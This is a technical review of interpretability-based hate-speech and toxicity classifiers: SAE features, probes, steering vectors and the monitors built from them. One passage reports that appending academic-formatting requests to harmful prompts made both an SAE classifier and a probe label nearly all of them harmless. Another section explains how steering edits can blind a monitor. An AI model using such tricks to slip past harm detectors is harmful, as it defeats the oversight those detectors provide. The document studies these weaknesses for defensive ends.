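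On texts unlike the training data, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 in French, where it didn't activate on the phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite on translated prompts. Their classifier could use many features of a larger model, and they had trained the SAE on extra biology text, so the SAE may have had better features for the subject. A hate filter built on a few features of a small model is closer to the "living room" case.

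Much of the disagreement comes down to pooling. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features pooled by their maximum with a probe on the last token. The SAE did better on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when both used the last token. They then gave the ordinary probe a way to use all the tokens too. Their attention-pooled probe learns two directions, one that decides how much weight each token gets and one that scores it. On the vermin comment, suppose it gives "vermin" 85% of the weight and the other three tokens 5% each. If the token scores equal the earlier readings, the result is

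0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 2.6

which is above the threshold of 2.0. With such probes among the choices, the SAE did better on only 8.7% of tasks.

This is a serious objection to Gallifant and colleagues' favourable results, which also came from comparing pooled SAE features with a last-token probe. Both teams used the same model and the same family of public SAEs, so these choices don't explain why their conclusions differ. Gallifant and colleagues point to feature selection. They used the whole dictionary, and argue that for multilingual toxicity this preserves more information than a short list of features. But their results on this are mixed, since short lists had lower peak scores but a higher average. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting activations to ones and zeros, which didn't help significantly.

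Nobody in this exchange tested the full list of ones and zeros against an attention-pooled probe on hate speech, which would be the most useful comparison for a forum. Until someone does, the broader evidence favours the probe, in line with the evaluations that Peng and colleagues reviewed. The probe may again do better because the SAE's copy of the hidden states is missing some information. When Bricken and colleagues gave their feature classifier an extra score computed from the missing part, it caught up with the classifier that used the hidden states where it had been behind.

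The probe also takes less computation. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. Its SAE has about 65,000 features, and the program has to compute all of them to find the strongest, which takes about 270 million multiplications. The model itself needs roughly 8 billion to process a token through all its layers, so the SAE adds only about 3%.

### The reasons behind a flag

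With the "any" rule, a moderator can see exactly why the program flagged a comment, because every flag comes entirely from a particular feature at a particular token. The screen could highlight "vermin" and show other comments that activate the same feature. Gallifant and colleagues' most accurate method, a logistic regression over 131,000 features, is harder to explain because hundreds of small weights may contribute to the decision.

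Bricken and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff with decision trees, which apply a short series of yes-or-no tests. The trees were easy to read but less accurate than logistic regression. One tree checked whether features for dangerous pathogens, for turning something into an aerosol and for keeping a pathogen alive had fired. A tree for hate could check for a hostility feature and then for a protected-group feature. This would match the two core conditions in the definition of hate speech better than flagging a comment whenever any one of a list of toxic features fires.

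Features can also reveal mistakes in the training data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated a feature for academic formatting, such as requests for an abstract or a word count, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, because such requests mostly came with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. They wrote three formatting requests and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the probe on hidden states then classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, so the SAE had exposed a weakness in the probe as well. A hate filter could have a similar flaw if, for example, the harmless comments in its training data came mostly from a forum where people sign their posts.

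An ordinary probe can also be partly interpreted. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature that did well at telling AI-written text from human text fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation. The SAE still has two advantages. It divides a verdict into several parts, and catalogues like Neuronpedia already describe many features. Those descriptions can mislead, though. The team found that a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

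*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a tool that ranks features by the classifier errors that accompany them. On a forum that already has a classifier, a moderator could ask for the features whose comments the classifier most often calls hateful when people had labelled them harmless. Five doctoral students tried the tool on a classifier of news topics and generally found the rankings helpful. But they saw only short snippets and sometimes could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong, so moderators would presumably need to see the whole comment. Some of the students also doubted the quality of the sparse autoencoder.

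If an operator lets a probe make the decision and shows SAE features as the explanation, the features could help a moderator find the relevant words quickly, but they would not be the reason for the verdict. The forum should therefore not present them as the reason when it tells users why it removed their comments.

### Classifiers that need no SAE

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, built a safety classifier that reads one layer of an unmodified model. They used linear discriminant analysis on 250 safe and 250 unsafe texts to compute a direction for every layer. This method resembles subtracting one class's average hidden state from the other's, but gives less weight to parts of the hidden state that vary a lot within each class. They chose the layer whose direction best separated another 100 texts, then trained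 a linear probe on that layer.

One of their tests used ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written texts in which the hate is mostly implicit. Of the tests here, it is the closest to comments like "Families like the [group] lower the tone". With logistic regression, the probes scored an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75, depending on the model. The smaller Llama Guard 3 scored 0.67 and the larger 0.54, while Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian scored below 0.25.

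The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 500 ToxiGen texts, while the other tools used their own definitions of harm. If about half of the test texts were toxic, flagging everything would also score 0.67. On a separate benchmark, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.99 for finance but only 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully capture subtle toxicity, which is a particular problem for a hate filter.

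They also argue that the direction plays a causal role in the model. Subtracting it from the hidden states of unsafe texts changed nearly all of their labels to "safe", while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. But the labels came from the same probe that supplied the direction, so the method largely guaranteed this change, as with the aggression signal in *SEDATE*. The result shows little about whether the model uses that direction when it writes.

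*HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2026) represents each class by a single vector, called a prototype, derived from as few as 50 examples. A prototype is usually the average of the examples' hidden states, and a new comment gets the label of the nearest prototype. In the toy model, the hateful average was (1.4, 2, 2.8) and the harmless average was (0.8, 2, 2). The vermin comment, at (1, 2, 3), has a squared distance of 0.20 from the first and 1.04 from the second, so it counts as hateful. This is equivalent to reading along d, the difference between the averages, with a threshold halfway between them. In the toy model, the threshold is 2.58 and the vermin comment's reading is 3.0.

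Proskurina and colleagues report that prototypes made from explicit hate also work on implicit hate, and vice versa. They also report that, for both kinds, the program can often stop comparing a comment with the prototypes at an early layer, which saves computing time. If this holds up on real forums, developers could adapt a filter with only 50 examples per class. However, the prototypes come from models already trained to detect hate or moderate content, so the method also relies on a much larger amount of earlier labelling. A general language model might not separate the two classes as well.

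## Making a moderation classifier more sensitive to aggression

A forum that already has a classifier may not want to replace it with one built from features, like the one in *Qwen-Scope*. If the existing classifier lets through too many hostile comments, engineers can make it flag more of them in four ways. They can lower its threshold, add the aggression direction to the hidden state of every comment, scale up the aggression feature so that a comment's score rises in proportion to the feature's activation, or retrain the classifier on examples they choose or generate using the feature.

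Of the two edits to the hidden state, adding the direction can have the same effect as changing the threshold, though both edits seem to fall between changing the threshold and retraining. Changing a threshold takes a minute, while retraining requires new labelled data.

### Adding a direction and scaling a feature

Many classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores the hidden state h with weights w and a constant b, as a linear probe does:

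s = w · h + b

Let v be the aggression direction, with length 1. If the engineer adds αv to the hidden state, the new score is

w · (h + αv) + b = s + α(w · v)

Since α, w and v are the same for every comment, every score rises by the same amount, α(w · v). The comments stay in the same order, and lowering the threshold by that amount instead would flag the same ones.

To scale the feature, the engineer first reads its activation in the comment, v · h, and then adds the direction in proportion. The hidden state becomes h + β(v · h)v, and the score becomes

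s + β(v · h)(w · v)

With β = 1, this doubles the activation. The increase now depends on the comment, so the order can change.

In this example, which uses invented scores and activations, the classifier flags comments that score at least 1.0, and w · v is 0.5. Comment A is "Families like the [group] lower the tone", which is hateful but contains no swearing. Comment B is "Holy shit, what a goal!" The engineer either adds 1.2v, which raises every score by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or scales the feature with β = 1.

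| Comment | Original score | Activation | Score after adding | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hate without swearing) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B (friendly swearing) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Adding flags both comments, while scaling flags only A. No threshold on the original scores could have flagged A without also flagging B, because B scored higher.

The example assumes that the feature responds to hostility. If the feature responded to profanity instead, its activations might be 0.2 for A and 2.0 for B. Scaling would then give A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.6, so the classifier would flag the football fan's comment and pass the hateful one.

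### What scaling can and cannot change

Scaling the feature before a linear layer is equivalent to changing that layer's weights to w + β(w · v)v, so it gives the classifier no new information about the comment. With β = 1, the classifier's weight on the aggression direction doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, and its other weights stay the same.

The classifier already learned a weight for this direction during training. If that weight was the best one for the training data, doubling it will make the classifier worse on similar data. Scaling it is more promising when the forum's comments differ from the training data, for example when the training data contained mostly crude insults but the forum's members express hostility in politer language.

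Strengthening the feature also has no effect if the classifier ignores it, because w · v is then zero. If w · v is negative, strengthening the feature lowers the scores. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) avoids this sign problem by first pointing each direction towards the class the researchers want to favour, so that a positive multiple always pushes towards that class.

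An activation computed as a dot product can also be negative. A comment with a score of 1.1 and an activation of −0.4 would drop to 0.9 after scaling, and the classifier would stop flagging it. The engineer can avoid this by scaling only positive activations. Most SAE features are never negative, so they need no extra step. If w · v is positive, scaling can then add flags but not remove them.

A rise in recall alone is weak evidence that a change was worthwhile, because false alarms usually rise too. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes language models that are already too sensitive and classify neutral statements, or even statements against hate, as harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, reports an improvement that came from the opposite change, lower sensitivity overall, and not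 from better judgment.

A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds so that the original and edited classifiers raise the same number of false alarms, then measure the recall of each. AUC is also useful because it depends only on the order of the scores, so neither lowering the threshold nor adding a direction before a linear layer changes it. If scaling doesn't improve AUC on the forum's own comments, lowering the threshold would work just as well.

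### When non-linear layers follow

The final score is converted into a probability non-linearly, but this doesn't affect the argument because a higher score always gives a higher probability. The argument changes if the engineer edits an earlier layer, because the same addition can have different effects on different comments after passing through the later layers.

Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until the aggression activation exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. The neuron outputs 1 for comment A, which has an activation of 2, and 0 for comment B, which has an activation of 0.2. If the engineer adds 0.8 to both activations, the output rises to 1.8 for A but stays at 0 for B. Because the addition raises only A's output, it can change the order of the classifier's final scores. Adding 2 instead would raise the output by 2 for A and by 1.2 for B, which is closer to a simple change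 of threshold.

Very large additions cause a different problem because most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it. If αv is much longer than the original hidden state, the rescaled state points almost exactly along v regardless of the comment. The comments' scores then move closer together, and the classifier loses its ability to tell them apart.

For a small addition, the change in score is about α(g · v), where g is the gradient, a list of how quickly the score changes with each number in the hidden state. In a linear layer g is w, but with non-linear layers it varies between comments. One backward pass through the model computes g, so the engineer can estimate the effect of an edit before making it.

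This estimate is useful because the feature that best detects a concept may have little effect on the output. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both results closely.

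### Experiments that come close

Searches of research preprints found no direct test of strengthening a hate feature inside a classifier, either on hate-speech datasets or on live comments. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) edits the internals of toxicity classifiers, but it suppresses attention heads instead. This reduced accuracy on ordinary text, and the loss mostly grew with the share of toxic items.

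In the closest experiment, from *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) used GPT-2 models and ten datasets, including one each of hateful tweets, offensive tweets and toxic news comments. For each layer, they found a direction with the two-averages method. They then added a small multiple of this direction to the last token's hidden state, or subtracted it, and measured how much a score at the end of the model changed.

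For some datasets, the effect of a push grew steadily towards the last layers, while for others it was about equally strong across a range of middle and late layers. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much energy (the sum of the squared sizes of the pushes) as the best combination of layers to produce the same change in the score.

Because the energy is the sum of the squared pushes, several small pushes use less of it than one large push. Suppose a push of size 1 moves the score by 3 at one layer and by 1 at another, and the engineer wants to move it by 1. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.1 do this with an energy of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Using only the weaker layer would take a push of 1 and ten times the energy. A smaller disturbance may do less damage to whatever else the hidden state represents, although Nettasinghe and Joseph did not measure this.

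They also built a simplified linear model of how a push travels through the layers, using only 32 numbers for each hidden state. In GPT-2 Large, it ranked the layers by effectiveness almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset. In the smallest GPT-2, the average correlation was 0.77.

In a large model, adding a direction may not be equivalent to changing the threshold, because the simplified model is different for each prompt. Even if the effect on each comment were perfectly linear, adding the direction could move one comment's score twice as far as another's. The published curves are averages over many comments, so they don't show whether the order of the scores changed. The score was the projection of the last hidden state onto the last layer's direction. The experiment didn't use a threshold to classify comments, so it has no figures for precision or recall.

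### Pushing emotion neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, changed a model's verdicts, though not on hate. They looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond selectively to one of six emotions, including anger and disgust, or to one of four rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm. To push the model towards "anger", they gave it sentences that were not angry and added to each anger neuron a fixed multiple of its average activation on angry sentences.

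After the push, the model assigned more sentences to the chosen category, for every emotion and rhetorical device. Zheng and colleagues count this as success because they wanted to show that they could control the prediction. But on a forum, labeling a calm comment as angry is a false alarm. A push that made the model answer "anger" every time would get a perfect score on their measure but be useless for moderation.

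When Zheng and colleagues set the anger neurons to zero, the model should have become worse at recognising anger, but its accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points. They suggest that other neurons took over. This result makes it hard to predict what strengthening the anger neurons would do.

A gentler method, which damps the activations by multiplying them by a factor below 1, gave the expected result. It reduced accuracy on anger by 10.1 points, and by a similar amount on another dataset. However, the procedure increases the damping whenever accuracy on separate development data does not fall, so it is partly designed to find a drop. Damping randomly chosen neurons in the same way would help show whether the drop is specific to the anger neurons.

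Another of their experiments is more relevant to moderation because it measured accuracy, which false alarms reduce. They added activations typical of rhetorical language while the model was identifying emotions. Adding hyperbole activations improved recognition of all six emotions, while adding humour activations improved recognition of anger and fear but worsened it for happiness and surprise. The hyperbole result could mean that the model uses signs of exaggeration to judge emotion. But adding the same activations to every input can also improve accuracy by correcting a model that chooses a label too rarely, which an engineer could do by adjusting a threshold.

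### Measuring what a classifier responds to

Concept activation vectors are one way to find out which kinds of aggression a classifier already responds to before making it more sensitive. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that Been Kim and colleagues introduced them for image classifiers in 2018. A typical use was to test whether stripes matter when a classifier labels an image as a zebra. The survey also describes a debugging method that takes a misclassified image and finds the mixture of concept vectors that would correct the label if added to the hidden state. Applied to an aggressive comment that the classifier missed, this method might show which concept the classifier gives too little weight.

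The use of concept activation vectors to measure a hate classifier's sensitivity goes back to Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They asked how a classifier trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would cope with the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. (Others have since used related vectors to measure a model's sensitivity to concepts such as gender, as in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026).)

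In one collection of pandemic tweets, 85% of the hateful tweets were explicit, meaning that a reader could recognise the insult or profanity without knowing anything about the pandemic. In a second collection, only 8% of a sample of the hostile tweets were explicit. A classifier trained on older Wikipedia comments had a recall of 78% on the first collection and 21% on the second. For example, it did not flag "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

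To explain the difference, Nejadgholi and colleagues chose 100 example tweets for each concept, such as explicit anti-Asian abuse. They averaged the hidden states of five randomly chosen examples to get a vector v, and repeated this 1,000 times. For each v, they calculated g · v on 2,000 random tweets. This product is positive if a small step along v would raise the tweet's abuse score. The sensitivity is the share of tweets with a positive product, averaged over the 1,000 vectors. They had first tried the usual method of training a linear classifier to separate concept examples from random texts, but they could not reproduce the results because these depended too much on which random texts were chosen.

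| Classifier's training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse (mostly implicit collection) | Implicit abuse (mostly explicit collection) | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Older tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Mostly implicit pandemic tweets | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two older classifiers were sensitive to explicit abuse but not reliably sensitive to implicit abuse, which is consistent with their recall. Only the classifier trained mostly on implicitly abusive tweets was sensitive to both kinds of abuse, and it did not respond to general hate against other groups. None of the classifiers treated neutral tweets about COVID-19 as a sign of abuse.

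A sensitivity of 0.96 means that strengthening the feature would raise the classifier's score in 96% of cases, but every increase could be tiny. To predict how much the score would change, the engineer needs the size of g · v.

The agreement with recall may also be less informative than it looks. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe the classifier's output layer as linear. If so, g is the same for every tweet, and each vector gets a sensitivity of exactly 0 or 1. The reported standard deviation of 0.41 is close to the 0.43 that a mixture of zeros and ones averaging 0.75 would have. Because v is the average of five examples' hidden states, w · v is the average score of those examples minus the constant b. The method then comes close to testing whether the classifier already gives such tweets high scores. An engineer with 100 labelled examples could learn much the same by running the classifier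 on them and counting how many it flags.

### Choosing new training examples

Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the measure to choose training data. They reasoned that a classifier that already catches explicit abuse would learn more from implicit examples. To find these among unsorted tweets, they averaged the hidden state of each tweet with those of two explicitly abusive ones and calculated the classifier's sensitivity to the resulting vector. The sensitivity stays near 1 if the new tweet is also explicit and drops if it is not. They call this score the tweet's degree of explicitness.

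They added the tweets with the lowest values, along with their labels, to the Wikipedia training data and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they added the tweets the classifier was least confident about, a common way to choose examples. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Added tweets | F1 on implicit collection | AUC on implicit collection | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
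| None | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 least confident | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The rise in AUC from 0.64 to 0.81 is the most important result for a forum, because it means the retrained classifier ranks the tweets better, which a change of threshold could not have achieved. The classifier also did as well as before on Wikipedia comments. It did better with 3,000 well-chosen tweets than with all 16,000, which would save a forum a lot of labelling.

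Choosing the added tweets by explicitness gave much higher recall than choosing them by confidence, but slightly lower precision. Nejadgholi and colleagues consider this acceptable because human moderators check the flagged posts. That reasoning doesn't apply to a forum that removes comments automatically. They also used the test results to pick how many tweets to add, so the best scores are somewhat too high. Still, choosing by explicitness did better for every number of added tweets except 5,000, where the two methods were about equal.

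If the output layer is linear, the method may work for a simpler reason. Averaging a tweet with two explicit ones lowers the sensitivity most when the tweet's own abuse score is very low. A low degree of explicitness would then mostly pick out tweets that the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Some of these are harmless, and the others are hostile tweets that it misclassifies with high confidence, whereas its least confident predictions lie near the threshold. Consistent with this, Nejadgholi and colleagues found that among tweets with a low degree of explicitness, the classifier was right about the non-hostile ones and wrong about the hostile ones. An engineer could test whether labelling the tweets with the lowest abuse scores works just as well, without any concept vectors.

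### Generating training examples by steering

A forum with few examples of a certain kind of abuse could steer a language model to write more of them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues tested this in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) for four kinds of bad output, including toxicity. They computed a direction from 128 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and added it to the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, while it wrote. They replaced the toxic half of a training set with the steered texts, trained a detector based on Mistral 7B, and tested it on real texts. They trained another detector on toxic texts that OLMo had written in response to a prompt, without steering.

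For toxicity, the detector trained on the original texts had an AUC of 0.926. Training it on texts the model wrote when asked for toxic text gave 0.836, and the best of 28 steering settings gave 0.814. For each of the other three kinds of output (unfaithfulness to a source, sycophancy and hallucination), at least one steering setting beat prompting, but across all the experiments only 41 of 136 settings did.

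Stronger steering usually made the texts less coherent and more alike. A detector trained on variations of one insult is unlikely to recognise a different one. Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the steering strength by the harmonic mean of three ratings, for how well the texts express the concept, how coherent they are and how varied they are. The harmonic mean is low whenever any one rating is low. With ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the harmonic mean is 0.24. This measure predicted the detectors' performance more consistently than ratings for concept and coherence alone, but only moderately well.

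The experiment provides little evidence about hate in particular, because Deshpande and colleagues counted a text as toxic if its toxicity score was in the top 40% of the dataset, whether or not it attacked a group. A steered model also tends to write whatever its direction represents. If the direction comes from crude insults, the new examples will probably be crude insults too, which the older classifiers in the anti-Asian abuse study already caught fairly well.

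Deshpande and colleagues replaced the real toxic texts with steered ones instead of adding to them, because adding hid the differences between the methods. When the detector was also trained on the original data, it performed about as well as with the original data alone, even if the steered texts were poor. Steering may therefore be most useful to developers who have hardly any real examples. A busy forum has plenty of real comments, so labelling a few thousand that its classifier misses seems a better use of effort.

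## Whether one feature can do both jobs

A forum that runs a chatbot and filters its members' comments would save work by using one hate feature for both jobs. Its engineer would search for a feature once, collect one set of labelled texts, and check one feature for false alarms and missed hate. If the feature missed antisemitic comments, replacing it with a better one would improve both the chatbot and the comment filter. *SEDATE* already uses one set of neurons to detect aggression and to reduce it.

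However, an edit and a monitor that used the same feature would miss the same hateful replies. Suppose the edit fails on 10 of 100 hateful replies because the feature stays inactive on them. The monitor would also miss all 10, whereas a separate detector with a recall of 80% would catch about 8 of them, provided its misses were unrelated to the feature's.

### Reserving one unit for toxicity

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, avoided the search for a feature by reserving one unit of an SAE for toxicity and training it on labels. They attached the SAE to the feed-forward part of layer 25 in Llama 3 8B and minimised the sum of two losses:

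‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖² + CE(sigmoid(h₀), y)

In this formula, x is the output of the feed-forward part, x̂ is the SAE's copy of it, h₀ is the value of the reserved unit, and y is the text's toxicity score from Perspective API, between 0 and 1. The left term measures the error in the copy. The right term is the cross-entropy, which gets smaller as sigmoid(h₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−h₀) gets closer to y. For a text with y = 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.33 when h₀ is 2 and 1.93 when h₀ is −2. Every token gets the score of its whole text, on the assumption that harmless words will average out.

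SCAR uses one reserved SAE unit both to detect toxicity and to change the model's activations, but the two jobs use different directions. The unit detects toxicity as a linear probe would, by computing h₀ = w · x + b, and the labels train w directly. To change the activations, SCAR uses the unit's decoder column, which is learned by training the SAE to reconstruct x accurately.

The feature h₀ rose steadily with the toxicity score on texts from RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots not used for training. The best single feature of an SAE trained without labels changed much less. Decision trees built on SCAR's features also needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 of 0.9. These results show that labels help an SAE isolate toxicity, but an ordinary probe trained on the same labels would have been a harder comparison.

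Härle and colleagues steered outputs by multiplying h₀ by a factor α and passing the SAE's copy to the rest of the model. Negative factors reduced toxicity by about 15% on average and by up to 30% on highly toxic prompts. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. In one example, the unsteered model continued a sentence about the American government by calling Americans "really stupid". The steered model was still critical but not insulting, writing that the White House would have made a big mistake.

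The edit multiplies the reading, h₀, by α, so its direction depends on the sign of h₀. With α = −100, an h₀ of 2 becomes −200, which pushes the token away from toxicity. But training gives harmless text a negative h₀, and −2 becomes +200, so the formula, taken literally, would push harmless tokens towards toxicity. Toxicity fell more on highly toxic prompts, which is consistent with this, though there was also more toxicity to remove.

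Perspective API supplied the training labels and the scores for both the detection tests and the steered output. If Perspective scores politely worded hate too low, the unit learns the same error and the evaluation can't reveal it.

### Shared vectors at every layer

In a newer approach, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues take one concept vector from each layer and use these vectors for both steering and monitoring. Their study appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News.

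At each layer, the method trains a predictor, a recursive feature machine (RFM), to recognise the concept from the hidden state. The predictor can be non-linear, so its gradient can differ from text to text. The method then finds the direction along which the prediction changes most across all the texts. Opposite gradients do not cancel. If the gradients on two texts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their average is zero, but the method still returns the direction (1, 0).

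They steer the model by adding a multiple of each layer's vector to the hidden state at that layer, and monitor it by feeding readings from all the layers into another classifier. The table shows F1 scores for detecting toxic messages in ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.705 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.682 | 0.729 | 0.705 |
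| RFM, best single layer | 0.566 | 0.686 | 0.627 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

The monitor did better than GPT-4o when asked to judge the messages (0.544) but worse than a classifier fine-tuned for ToxicChat (0.772). Combining the layers improved the results more than choosing RFM over logistic regression did. The best monitor therefore combines many readings, and no single steering vector would detect toxicity as well.

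These figures cover only monitoring, and they concern toxicity rather than hate. The steering experiments included translating Python into JavaScript, changing the rating in a product review and writing in the style of Shakespeare. Success at those tasks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that steering with the toxicity vectors would make a chatbot less hateful.

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that the same vectors can both detect a concept and steer a model toward it. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart by their characters, so there is no obvious reason why a direction that separates them should also make a model translate. They regard the explanation as an open question.

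### Why the best detector may be a poor edit

A probe uses whatever predicts the label, which can include information about things other than hate. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Hate adds (2, 0) to it, and each unit of swearing adds (1, 1). The best way to detect hate is to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels out the swearing. The reading direction is therefore (1, −1).

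A hateful comment with one unit of swearing has the hidden state (3, 1) and a probe reading of 2. Subtracting (1, −1) gives (2, 2) and lowers the reading to 0. But (2, 2) is also the hidden state of a comment with no hate and two units of swearing, so the edit has doubled the swearing represented in the model's state. Subtracting (2, 0), which is what hate added, gives (1, 1) and leaves the swearing unchanged. The probe reads 0 after either edit, so its reading can't be used to distinguish the good edit from the bad one.

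If the hateful and harmless texts contain equal amounts of swearing, the difference between their averages is (2, 0). The two-averages method would then give the better direction for writing, while a probe gives the better one for reading.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three instruction-trained models. They tested a series of directions ranging from the difference between the averages to a discriminant, which corrects for how the numbers vary together, as (1, −1) does in the example. For each direction, they measured how well it detected truthfulness or sentiment and how strongly it steered the model at the same level of side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the averages than the best detection direction was.

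The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Neither concept tested was hate, so an engineer building a hate filter would have to repeat the comparison.

Beaglehole and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When they steered models to translate Python into JavaScript, directions from regression and RFM worked better than the difference between averages. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. The results may disagree because the studies steered different concepts. It could also matter that Sadeghi and Becker held the side effects constant, while Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the steering strength for the best result. Either way, the different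 directions need to be compared on hateful output.

### What a clear label says about steering

Engineers often choose an SAE feature for its clear label, which raises a related question. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had another judge rate the steered output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria (expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent) and took the harmonic mean of the ratings.

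Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. A τ of 1 would mean that the more interpretable SAE steered better in every pair, and 0 would mean no relationship. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and there was no clear relationship in the least sparse ones.

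Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much strengthening them changed the model's probabilities for the next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, interpretability was no longer linked to steering.

Interpretability is not the same as the ability to detect hate, so the study doesn't show that good detectors steer badly. A feature that fires only on the word "Birmingham" would be easy to describe and predict but useless to a moderator. The study also compared average scores for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best hate detector within one SAE would also be its best feature for steering. It does show that a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will change the output.

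### Readings taken after the edit

A monitor can also fail because the edit changes the number it reads, as with *SEDATE*'s aggression signal. Suppose the chatbot's output includes the vermin comment, with a reading of 3.0, and the football fan's comment, at 1.92. The table shows what a monitor would read after each of four treatments.

| Edit | Vermin comment | Football fan's comment |
|---|---|---|
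| None | 3.0 | 1.92 |
| Subtract 3d from everything | 0 | −1.08 |
| Ablate the feature | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3d only above 2.0 | 0 | 1.92 |

Constant steering keeps the comments in the same order, so the engineer can correct the monitor by lowering its threshold from 2.0 to −1.0. Ablation removes the difference between the comments, so no threshold can separate them. The gated edit is the most misleading because it gives the harmless comment the higher hate score.

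The engineer can avoid this by reading the feature before editing it. SCAR does this within its layer, because the SAE computes h₀ before multiplying it by α. The order is harder to preserve when the edits cover many layers, as in Beaglehole and colleagues' steering, because a monitor at layer 20 would read a hidden state that edits at earlier layers had already changed.

Reading first also doesn't remove the effects of edits to earlier tokens, because attention copies information from those tokens to later ones. This isn't a problem for a gate, which should respond to the model's current state. But to judge a finished reply, the program should run the text through the unedited model. This takes one extra pass, which is usually much faster than writing the reply because the model can process all the tokens at once.

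### Judging hate with the hate feature turned down

If the same model generates text and judges comments, suppressing its hate feature to filter its outputs might make it worse at recognising hate. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* that earlier methods confuse the neurons that detect toxicity with those that generate it, and that suppressing both damages recognition.

Their alternative, EigenShift, changes only the final layer, which converts the last hidden state into a score for each word. It splits this layer's matrix into perpendicular directions, finds the ones with higher average readings in toxic output than in harmless output, and weakens the layer's response to them. The hidden states for a given text stay the same, so a probe that reads them works as before. But a model that writes its verdict in words still has to use the edited layer.

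Shaik and colleagues report that toxicity fell by 58% and perplexity rose by 3.62. They call the rise in perplexity minimal, but their combined score for toxicity and perplexity implies that it was about 60%, which is not small. Neither toxicity nor perplexity measures whether the model can still recognise hate, so their argument about recognition needs a more direct test.

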